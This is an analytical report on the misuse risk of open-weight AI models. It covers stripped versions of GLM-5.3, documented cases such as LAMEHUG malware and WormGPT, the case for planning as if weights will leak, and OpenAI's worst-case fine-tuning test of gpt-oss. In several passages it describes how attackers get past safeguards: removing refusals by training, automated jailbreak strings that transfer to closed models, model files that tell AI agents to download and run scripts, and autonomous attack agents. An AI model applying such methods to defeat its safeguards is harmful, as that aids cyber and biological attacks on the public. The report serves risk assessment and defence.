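Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but not every model without refusals counts as one of these. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. It did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and not others. In November the same creator still had another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals on the site, which users could get by accepting some conditions. Similarly advertised models from other people were also still available.

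A rule about a model's purpose is hard to enforce because an uploader can satisfy it by giving the model an innocuous title. Judging models by their abilities would make more sense. A small 2024 model stripped of its safeguards adds little to what a criminal can already do, whatever its title, but a stripped GLM-5.3 is among the best hacking tools anyone can download. Hugging Face could ask for proof of identity before people download stripped versions of the few most capable models, without adding this check for the thousands of others.

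Under stricter rules, the fraudster might give up or settle for something weaker. The criminal group could remove the original model's safeguards on its own, and the state programme certainly could. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, also distinguished what determined criminals can do for themselves from mass distribution.

Downloading a stripped model also carries some risk for the user. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that security researchers found five malicious model collections on Hugging Face, several labelled "uncensored". Two contained a Windows trojan (a program that secretly gives an attacker access), and the other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one file was still available from another host, where it had 173 downloads. Experts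 are more likely to notice such tricks, so this is mainly a problem for people like the fraudster.

People can use an uncensored model without running it themselves. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers such models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser. The company says the service is for defenders who need to imitate attackers, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article was published. Customers don't need hardware that can run the model, and they need almost no technical skill. They do give up some privacy, because the company could keep logs, and it could also close their accounts, much as the original provider could have.

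### What the weights do not supply

Running a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes roughly one server with eight large AI chips. Tse and colleagues seem too reassuring when they conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Anthropic's figures for stripping the model work out at $2 per chip-hour, so eight chips would cost $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for 30 days. The fraudster's $800 would pay for only 50 hours, but the criminal group could pay for a month with less than 3% of its budget.

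Attackers can also use hardware that belongs to someone else. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own models there. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes others who look for models that companies have left open to the internet. The owner pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous. A shortage of chips therefore limits the number of people who can run the largest models more than it limits the kinds of people.

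#### Software and hacking skill

A model by itself only produces text. To break into a network, it also needs software that runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. Free software for agents already does much of this. The security company Symantec captured the instructions for one attack agent, which came with about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the internet for targets and copying exposed databases. Criminals can share tools like these as easily as they share a stripped model.

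The weights give those who hold them a lot of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

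Other open-weight models are much weaker than GLM-5.3. In a test that required models to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are also open-weight, never succeeded.

Low success rates are less of an obstacle for someone who can keep trying. In Anthropic's other test, GLM-5.3 built a working browser attack in about 12% of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one working attack. In practice, repetition would help less because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. A closed provider might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, but a group that runs its own copy has no provider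 to stop it.

Agents can also replace some of an organisation's people. *BOSSAI*, a report by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Zhang's ratings would put one person in the lowest tier for organisation, which is now a weaker guide to how many targets that person can attack. But the ransom group still needs ways to receive and launder the money. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes an underground economy of payment services and people who sell access to hacked networks. Saxe thinks private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once, since no single task holds it back.

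#### Laboratory skill and materials

Biological weapons are harder to make. Zhang draws on studies which found that a lack of tacit knowledge held back past weapons programmes. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down, such as recognising by eye that a cell culture is going wrong. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it made sarin, but it failed to make weapons from anthrax or botulinum toxin.

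AI models can help with the written part of the knowledge. Zhang cites a 2026 trial in which novices with access to leading language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices who had only internet search. But the participants only answered questions and didn't have to make anything work in a laboratory. The models were also mostly closed and had their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't measure how much an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would help.

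Weights can't supply a pathogen, equipment or months of practice, so the fraudster would make almost no progress. The state programme faces few of these limits because it has laboratories, materials and experienced staff. It also needs a model's advice least, although a model might speed up its planning.

Zhang's own example of a worrying actor, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, falls between the two. The researcher works alone, has access to a university laboratory, and is willing to spend several months, but has less than $1,000 and only basic skill with AI. The training and laboratory access are the hardest things to get, and someone else's stripped model could make up for the lack of AI skill. An average of the six ratings would hide this and make the researcher look unremarkable. Zhang suggests that a model would help such a person more with planning and logistics than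 with basic biology.

The remaining limits on these actors depend heavily on the type of harm. Fraud requires little more than a small model and a way to receive money. Cyberattacks with the strongest open-weight models still require money or access to someone else's servers, but organised criminals have both. The need for laboratory skill and materials remains a serious obstacle to biological attacks for nearly everyone outside the small group with relevant training.

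### Documented misuse in 2025 and 2026

One of the clearest cases is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. The Ukrainian team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware accessed the model through Hugging Face's interface, so the attackers gave up the privacy of running their own copy.

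Criminals also sell access to models for harmful use. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on xAI's Grok through xAI's interface. The sellers evidently cared more about whether a model would produce harmful output than about whether its weights were open.

Another case turned out to be a false alarm. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write its attack scripts. Researchers at New York University had built the program as an experiment. It showed that such an attack was possible, but no criminals had used it.

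The 2026 reports describe more ambitious operations but give less detail about the models. Hultquist said that one of the groups involved in putting models on hacked servers was a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States, but he didn't name its model. A group needs a model's weights to install it, and no theft of weights from a leading company has been publicly confirmed, so the group most likely used an open-weight model.

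Symantec caught an attack agent with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, which told the model to find targets, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the case is good evidence of what the operators wanted but weaker evidence of what they had achieved. The operators were also looking for any model they could reach, including closed models that companies pay for.

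The longest record of harm concerns image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has reported since 2023 that offenders make such images with openly released models on their own computers. Investigators know about this because they find the images. They usually have much less reason to suspect a particular kind of model when they find a phishing email or malicious code.

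### Why most known cases involve closed models

Anthropic can read what people ask Claude to do. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. CBS News points out that Anthropic could find and ban the accounts behind the biological cases partly because its models run on its own systems. A company that publishes weights can write such a report only about people who use its own website or interface.

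This makes a simple count of known cases very misleading. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a closed model and 1,000 others misuse a downloaded one. If the closed provider catches and reports 20% of the first group, and outsiders find out about 1% of the second, the public record will contain 200 cases of closed-model misuse and 10 of open-weight misuse, even though the same number of people misused each model. The same 10 open-weight cases could also come from 100 people if outsiders discovered 10% of them. Estimating how many people misused the downloaded model therefore requires knowing the discovery rate as well as the number of known cases.

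Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of closed models' interfaces to infer how people misuse similar downloaded models. This could help identify types of misuse, such as new kinds of fraud. It is less reliable for estimating how much misuse occurs, because people who choose a private copy to avoid detection probably differ from those who make the same requests on a monitored service.

Researchers can sometimes get better evidence from attackers' mistakes. Biasini (2026) analysed prompt records that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' machines in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* The records came from cloud-based tools such as Claude Code, but similar ones could show how someone used a local model. This method would still find mostly careless people, as Symantec's decoy did. A competent state programme that runs its model on isolated machines may leave no evidence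 for either method to find.

Criminals buy stolen access to Claude and ChatGPT, which is some indirect evidence that open-weight models stripped of their safeguards don't do everything they want. But a stolen account can cost as little as $6 a month, while renting enough chips to run GLM-5.3 costs about $16 an hour. Some criminals may be choosing closed models only because they are cheaper, and would switch if providers got better at blocking stolen accounts or if a smaller open-weight model became good enough.

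## Planning as if the weights will become public

Outsiders can get a model's weights through leaks, theft or mistakes. A cautious provider could therefore adopt the assumption of public weights, which means making decisions as if its weights will one day be public, even if it never intends to publish them. The mildest version only requires the provider to know what it would do after losing control of its weights, while under the strictest it would refuse to train some models at all.

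### Where the idea comes from

Seger and colleagues gave an early version of this idea in a 2023 footnote, writing that "we should expect model weight leaks to be frequent". They reasoned that weights come in fairly small files, usually under 256 GB, which people can share without leaving a trace, and they pointed to the LLaMA leak. GLM-5.3 takes up about three times that much space, but it is still easy to move. They were writing only about developers who publish their training code but withhold the weights, and they didn't advise anyone to act as if a leak were certain.

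The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to a rule in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft for public comment. The draft advises companies to develop models that "rely on confidentiality", meaning models that would be too dangerous in the wrong hands, only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. Before training, a company would estimate what the model will be able to do and combine that with an estimate of how likely theft is, rather than treating theft as certain. If the result exceeded the risk the company had decided to accept, it would change or halt the project.

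In the second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST kept the condition but moved it from a headline objective into a list of recommendations. It also added the words "if necessary" to the objective on protecting models, because only some models pose enough risk to need careful storage.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online essay from February 2026, applies similar reasoning to open-weight models. It examines the defences that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his own essay: training Claude to behave well, using software to block dangerous answers, and keeping powerful AI away from bad actors. It objects that nearly all of these defences assume bad actors don't have the weights. The objection is about open models, but the same defences would fail if a closed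 model were stolen.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and where the likeness fails

Cryptographers have planned for the loss of their designs since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Only the key, a short setting that users can change, should be secret. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army changes its keys and keeps using the same design. Modern encryption follows the same principle. The methods that protect bank payments are public, and experts have spent decades looking for flaws in them.

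Planning for public weights shares Kerckhoffs's assumption that an adversary will obtain the system, but it can't adopt his solution of relying on a secret key. Once the weights are out, the provider has no secret left that could make them safe. An army that changes its key makes the stolen one useless for new messages, but when a provider trains new weights, the old ones work as well as before. The passwords and filters that control access to the model don't work like a key either, because a thief who runs the model at home doesn't need to get past them.

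Kerckhoffs's advice applies much better to a model's possible targets. If a browser's makers have fixed every flaw a hacking model can find, the browser is safe from that model no matter who holds the weights. A company that sells DNA can refuse a dangerous order whether a person or a model planned it. Defences like these don't depend on keeping the model secret, so a provider should want them in place before its weights get out.

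### The argument and its premises

The argument for the assumption has four steps:

1. Over the years in which a model is dangerous, there is more than a small chance that its provider will lose control of the weights.
2. The provider can't reverse the loss.
3. After the loss, the safeguards that the provider runs no longer apply.
4. The danger to judge is therefore that of the model without protection.

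A provider should therefore train, store and release models only in ways that would be acceptable even if the weights became public.

#### How likely a loss is

If we assume a 5% chance each year that the weights leak or are stolen, the chance over five years is 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance and on how long the model stays dangerous.

| Chance of loss per year | Over four months | Over one year | Over five years |
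|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 7% | 20% | 67% |

We can't tell from past cases which row is right. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. But Meta and Mistral had already sent the leaked models to outsiders, so these cases are a poor guide to weights that never leave the provider's machines.

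Recent reports about AI companies' security make the lower rows more plausible. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the two companies are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, meaning they could stop most criminals but not leading intelligence services. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' security, gave a similar judgement on the record in World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the security assessments place both companies below the third level. These reports suggest that a capable state could steal the weights if it tried hard,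 but they don't show how often states will try.

The five-year column may overstate how long the danger lasts. A leaked or stolen model adds to the danger only while it can do something harmful that open-weight models can't. If open-weight models catch up in about four months, the chance of a leak or theft in that time, at 5% a year, is only 1.7%. The danger lasts longer for an ability that open-weight developers deliberately leave out of their models, such as detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous.

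But providers keep training new models. If a company always has one model that is ahead of the public ones, and each year there is a 5% chance that its weights leak or are stolen, the company has a 23% chance of losing at least one leading model in five years. If five companies are in this position and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses a model is 72%. A government has to plan for a loss at any of the five, so it can be alarmed by a yearly risk that each company finds tolerable.

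#### Whether a loss is permanent

This premise is the strongest of the four, because nobody can delete copies they can't find. A provider can sometimes interrupt a theft, for instance by cutting the connection when the intruder has copied only a tenth of the file, but this only helps if nobody has a working copy yet.

#### Which safeguards stop working

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Seger and colleagues report, for example, that deleting a single line of code disabled the safety filter of the image model Stable Diffusion.

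A theft could also weaken the safeguards on the copies that the provider still runs. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. Seger and colleagues point out that the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers didn't have. A thief with a closed model's weights would probably find such strings more easily, and could sell them to people who use that model through its interface.

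A thief still needs chips to run the model, and laboratory skill and materials to make a biological weapon, so Cappos goes too far if he means that nothing is left to stop misuse. Because these obstacles never depended on the provider, a fair test of the unprotected model should account for them.

### Certainty and probability

The argument's last step is its weakest. If there is a 23% chance of a loss, the provider should take the danger of the unprotected model seriously, but it doesn't follow that the provider should ignore the 77% chance that no loss occurs.

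Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 50, and there is a 20% chance that its weights become public, which would do harm worth 100. The expected harm is 20, which leaves an expected gain of 30, so a provider that goes by expected value would train the model. A provider that treats publication as certain would count the full harm of 100 and decide not to train it, even though the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm.

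A provider that goes by expected value should proceed if the chance of publication is lower than the benefit divided by the harm. In this example the limit is 50%. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the limit would be 0.5%, and even the 1% row of the table exceeds that within a year. The two methods therefore usually give the same answer when the harm is very large. Assuming publication is too strict for small harms, because the provider would give up many useful models for little safety.

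Expected value also depends on the probability that the weights become public, which providers are badly placed to estimate. Suppose a company puts that probability at 0.1% when it is really 5%, and publication would cause harm of 10,000. The company calculates an expected harm of 10, well below the benefit of 50, when the correct figure is 500. Thefts can stay hidden for years, so the company may never learn that it was wrong. It also has a commercial reason to prefer the lower estimate.

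The company may not bear the harm either. If 95% of the harm falls on other people, a company that considers only its own losses counts a harm of 100 as 5, and it would train the model in the first example even if publication were certain. So outsiders have good reason to set a fixed rule for the worst harms, even though a perfectly informed and impartial provider would do better with a calculation. NIST's drafts leave both the estimate and the acceptable level of risk to the company.

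### Three versions of the rule

People who agree that providers should plan as if the weights will become public can mean very different things by it. The table applies three versions of the idea to a closed model that can build working attacks on web browsers.

| Version | What it demands | What happens to the browser-attacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | Decide in advance what to do if the weights get out | The provider trains it and keeps a plan ready |
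| Matched protection | Test the model without safeguards, and choose security to fit the results | The provider trains it only if it can keep likely thieves out |
| Publishable models only | Never train a model that would be too harmful to publish | The provider doesn't train it, or leaves out the dangerous skill |

A contingency plan takes a few weeks of staff time and an occasional drill. It is worth having even if the chance of losing the weights is 1%, just as offices with good wiring still have fire exits. But it doesn't make a loss less likely, and a provider could use it as an excuse to avoid more expensive measures.

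NIST recommends roughly this kind of matched protection, in which companies assess what an attacker could achieve with the weights and other tools, and strengthen security as the risk from the model grows. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also calls for testing a model with its protections off before approving it for download. The same test would be just as useful for a model that DeepSeek meant to keep closed, since a thief would also have the model without its protections.

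The main drawback of this version is slower work. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security requires isolated networks, strict control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which would slow a company down while its competitors carry on. Sometimes the necessary security may not exist. RAND found in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach the highest level on RAND's security scale. A company whose model needed that level would have to wait to train it, so matched protection can become a temporary ban on training.

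Under the publishable-models-only version, even perfect security would not justify training a model that would be unacceptable in public. This version's advantage over the others is that a provider doesn't have to estimate the chance of theft or trust its own security. But if every model a provider trains would be acceptable in public, the provider has no safety reason to keep any of them closed, and its security protects only its income.

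Matched protection is the best default of the three. The publishable-models-only rule makes sense for a few abilities whose misuse could kill millions before outside defences could stop it. Guiding an untrained person through making a pandemic virus might be one such ability. Applied to every harmful ability, the rule would prohibit models whose benefits far outweigh their likely damage.

### Objections to the assumption

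#### A thief may keep the weights secret

An intelligence service that steals a model has good reasons not to share it, so treating every loss as publication can overstate the expected harm. Suppose the 20% chance of a loss consists of a 15% chance that a state steals the weights and keeps them private, and a 5% chance that they become public. If the private copy would cause a harm of 30, the expected harm is 9.5 (4.5 from the private copy and 5 from publication), less than half of the earlier figure.

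This is a good objection to using one number for all losses, but a provider can't rely on the thief to keep the weights private. A state could use a private copy for attacks that do more harm than a public leak would. The state's staff could also leak the copy, and the provider would have no control over how well the state guards it.

Outsiders can gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, describes a reported breach that April in which an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched the model's limited release. The group could use the model, but Anthropic was still running it and could shut the group out. A plan that treated this breach like a theft of weights would have caused a lot of needless alarm.

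#### If the weights will leak anyway, the provider might as well publish them

A provider that published its weights because they might leak would make the loss certain and immediate. Suppose publication now would do 100 units of harm, and better defences halve that figure every year. If the provider instead keeps the weights, with a 5% chance of losing them to the public at the start of each year, the expected harm over five years is only about 9 units. Most of the difference comes from the 77% chance that the weights stay private for all five years, and some from the extra time defenders have to prepare.

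How many groups hold the weights also matters. One government holding a stolen copy is a serious problem, but a different one from every criminal group being able to download the weights within hours.

A better argument for publishing is that attackers with a stolen model would have an advantage over defenders who can't get it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related point in a July 2026 letter described by CBS News, writing that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". Some signatories have commercial reasons to favour open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people run them on. Their point is still sound, but a provider can meet much of the need by giving defenders access through an interface, without giving attackers the weights.

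#### Other companies will soon release something as good

If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model next spring, a provider that spends heavily on guarding its own weights may delay public access to the dangerous abilities by only a few months. That is a reason to spend less on preventing theft, but not on preparing for public weights, because the abilities will soon be public whether or not anyone steals the provider's weights.

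*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* estimated in February 2026 that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and concluded that nobody had a plan for the worst risks once open models caught up. In an earlier exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, was more hopeful, though not confident. He thought that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, governments would have far stronger closed models that could find the terrorists or limit the damage.

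The essay replies that this would take worldwide surveillance of people who use AI, set up within about two years and with the agreement of rival powers. That is a strong reply. Kokotajlo's answer also requires closed models to be far ahead at the right moment, but testers in 2026 measured gaps of only a few months. A few months could matter more if progress became much faster, as he expects, but a provider would be reckless to base its safety plan on that forecast.

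#### The strict version would end frontier training

The rule of training only publishable models would probably have stopped Anthropic from training Mythos 5, whose hacking skills it offers only to vetted organisations. Those skills also help defenders find and fix flaws. If only careful companies followed the rule, they would fall behind the careless ones, and the world might end up with more dangerous models and fewer people working on defences.

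A supporter could reply that the rule forbids only dangerous abilities. A provider could still train a model excellent at mathematics, translation and ordinary programming. It could also wait, since Seger and colleagues expect that some models too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish later, as society gets better at coping with the risks.

The reply works fairly well for biology, where a provider can try to leave a narrow body of knowledge out of the training data, but it works badly for hacking. Z.ai found that GLM-5.3's hacking skills grew faster than it expected, and a model that understands software well enough to repair it will often understand how to break it. A rule that covered every such skill would come close to banning the leading programming models. A company following it would also have to predict a model's abilities before training, or discard the model if tests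 found the prohibited skills.

### What to do when the weights get out

Even a provider that rejects the stricter versions of this approach needs a contingency plan. It would have little time to write one after its weights leaked or were stolen, and some of the most useful steps take months.

#### The first day, and whom to notify

The provider first has to stop the loss from getting worse. Its staff should cut the connection the intruder used, save the logs, and work out which model and how much of the file the intruder took. They should also assume that the intruder is still in the network until they have checked, because a thief who took one model may try to take another. NIST recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for the response and considering drills. Staff can use a drill to settle who has the authority to shut down a profitable service in the middle of the night.

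A good plan would be faster than the legal deadlines for telling governments, and would cover more people:

- the national cybersecurity agency and the police, who may know about related break-ins;
- other AI companies, since the same intruder may be inside their networks;
- model-hosting sites and cloud companies, with a way to recognise the stolen file;
- makers of software that the model can attack, and DNA suppliers if it has dangerous biological knowledge.

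How soon the provider should tell the public depends on whether the weights are already circulating. If they are on a message board, secrecy protects nobody, and an early announcement helps people prepare. If the thief seems to be keeping them private, the provider may want to wait a few days so that software makers can start on repairs before criminals go looking for a copy. The plan should limit this delay, because an embarrassed company will be tempted to keep extending it.

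#### What defenders need

Defenders need to know what the model can do without its refusals. The provider should keep a summary of its tests on the unprotected model ready to send them, including the kinds of attack at which the model succeeded and how often. Defenders also need to use the model without the refusals that hampered Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in. A provider could approve a list of defenders now and give them emergency access with fewer restrictions on the day the weights leak or are stolen. The list should include security firms, and also hospitals and power companies or at least the firms that protect them.

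The provider's own customers may need help too. Stolen weights make it easier to find ways past the hosted copy's refusals, so the provider should tighten that copy's filters and watch it for new kinds of misuse.

#### What to patch first

Suppose the model had found 400 software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Twelve are in programs that run on more than a billion devices, and the model had already built working attacks for five of them. The provider should call the makers of those five programs within the hour. If it emailed all 400 reports in the order it found the flaws, it could leave the most urgent one until the end of the week. Reporting the flaws before the loss would have been better still, since the plan doesn't need to cover flaws that have already been fixed.

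Some fixes take so long that they help only if they begin before a theft. Daily Sabah reports that in early December 2026, leading American companies including Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to adopt advanced encryption immediately because of concerns about AI models' ability to solve complex mathematical problems. The US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. World Journal adds that rivals could steal the discoveries or make them through their own research, and could then in theory decrypt much sensitive Western data.

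Replacing encryption across millions of devices takes years, and new encryption can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. A provider whose model can break a common form of encryption should therefore warn people without waiting for a theft. The warning helps even if the weights stay secure, because a rival could make the same discovery on its own.

#### What providers have published

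METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a US research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies it describes set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit the companies to testing for them. These commitments specify when a company should add protection, but not what it should do if that protection fails. It is unclear whether any of the twelve has published a full plan for responding to leaked or stolen weights.

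Under its August 2025 framework, if xAI learned of an imminent catastrophe, it would notify law enforcement, close the accounts involved and, if necessary, shut down the system. Of these steps, only notifying law enforcement would help after a theft, because closing accounts and shutting down xAI's servers would not affect a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they would respond to critical safety incidents, but its definition of such incidents excludes most thefts of weights.

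Companies have a reason to keep private the parts of a plan that would show a thief which signs of a break-in the security staff look for. They could publish the rest, including how many hours they would take to warn software makers, who would get emergency access to the model, and the longest they would stay silent. Outsiders could then hold them to those promises.

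## Testing and training a model for public weights

To plan for the loss of its weights, a provider needs to know what the model can do once a determined attacker has removed its safeguards. Ordinary safety tests mostly check whether the released model refuses harmful requests. In worst-case testing, the provider's staff remove the refusals, train the model on harmful tasks, and measure what it can do. A provider can also try to make the weights less useful to an attacker by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or making its safeguards harder to remove.

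### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test on gpt-oss-120b before publishing it and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, data on the harmful subject, and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker couldn't build a similar model from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further.

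The testers used OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained a biology version to search the web, answer biology questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained a cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles that players solve by breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

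They compared the results with three existing open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. If the specialised versions of gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that they were below High too.

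#### Biology results

The expert scores in this table come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Gpt-oss trained for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong individual; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
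| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

The model was good at written questions but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, although on most tests another open-weight model scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the specialised versions averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528.

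#### Cyber results

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, the cyber version scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without help.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model that fails once often fails again in the same way. If attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, 27 attempts would give a 75% chance of solving a challenge. An attacker looking for flaws in public code could make hundreds of attempts, but one attacking a live network would risk discovery.

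#### What the study concluded

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add some biological capability but "does not significantly advance frontier capabilities in biorisk". They believed the marginal risk was small, cautioned that the results were noisy, and said their findings contributed to the decision to release. They left the final judgement on risk to OpenAI's wider process, in which its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in biology or cyber.

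Shorter summaries of the study can give a different impression. For example, the model card calls the cyber results comparable to o3's, whereas the study puts gpt-oss below o3. The study also doesn't prove that gpt-oss added no risk. And o3 wasn't the most dangerous model available for comparison, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

The comparison probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because the testers gave it extra training but not the other open-weight models, which might also have improved with it. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss could therefore have been smaller than the scores suggest.

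### What a worst-case test can miss

Wallace and colleagues' attempt to find "the ceiling for adversarial misuse" gives a lower bound on the worst case, because it shows what one team achieved with particular data and tools. The result is still reassuring about weaker attackers, since few groups had training tools as good as OpenAI's in 2025, but less so about attackers who have something the testers lacked.

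An attacker might have more data than the testers used. The cyber training set included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The testers also didn't try retraining the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. METR (2025), which reviewed the test, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and publishes the improved weights for others to build on, a case OpenAI placed outside the scope of the study. The start-up could have honest motives, and an attacker would still benefit from the retraining without paying for it.

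Attackers' methods can also improve after the test. If the cost of a given amount of harmful training halves every eight months, training that cost $1 million in August 2025 would cost $125,000 two years later. OpenAI could repeat the test with the new methods, but it couldn't recall the model if the result was worse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month.

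Better software around the model could matter even more. Most of the cyber version's failures came from misjudging time limits, making mistakes with its tools and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Software that keeps track of a long task and divides it among several agents might fix some of these problems without further training. The testers tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points, but their software was fairly simple.

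The test also creates a security problem, because the specialised versions are more useful to an attacker than the original. OpenAI did not publish them. To reduce the risk from theft, a provider should guard such versions at least as well as its main model and delete them when it no longer needs them.

METR's review was limited. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations and partly addressed a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss was just below those thresholds or far below them.

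### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests afterwards, so the knowledge remains if an attacker removes the refusals. They can try to prevent this by filtering documents on a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data.

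#### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured the models' knowledge of virology and laboratory methods that is fairly harmless but related to what someone making a biological weapon would need.

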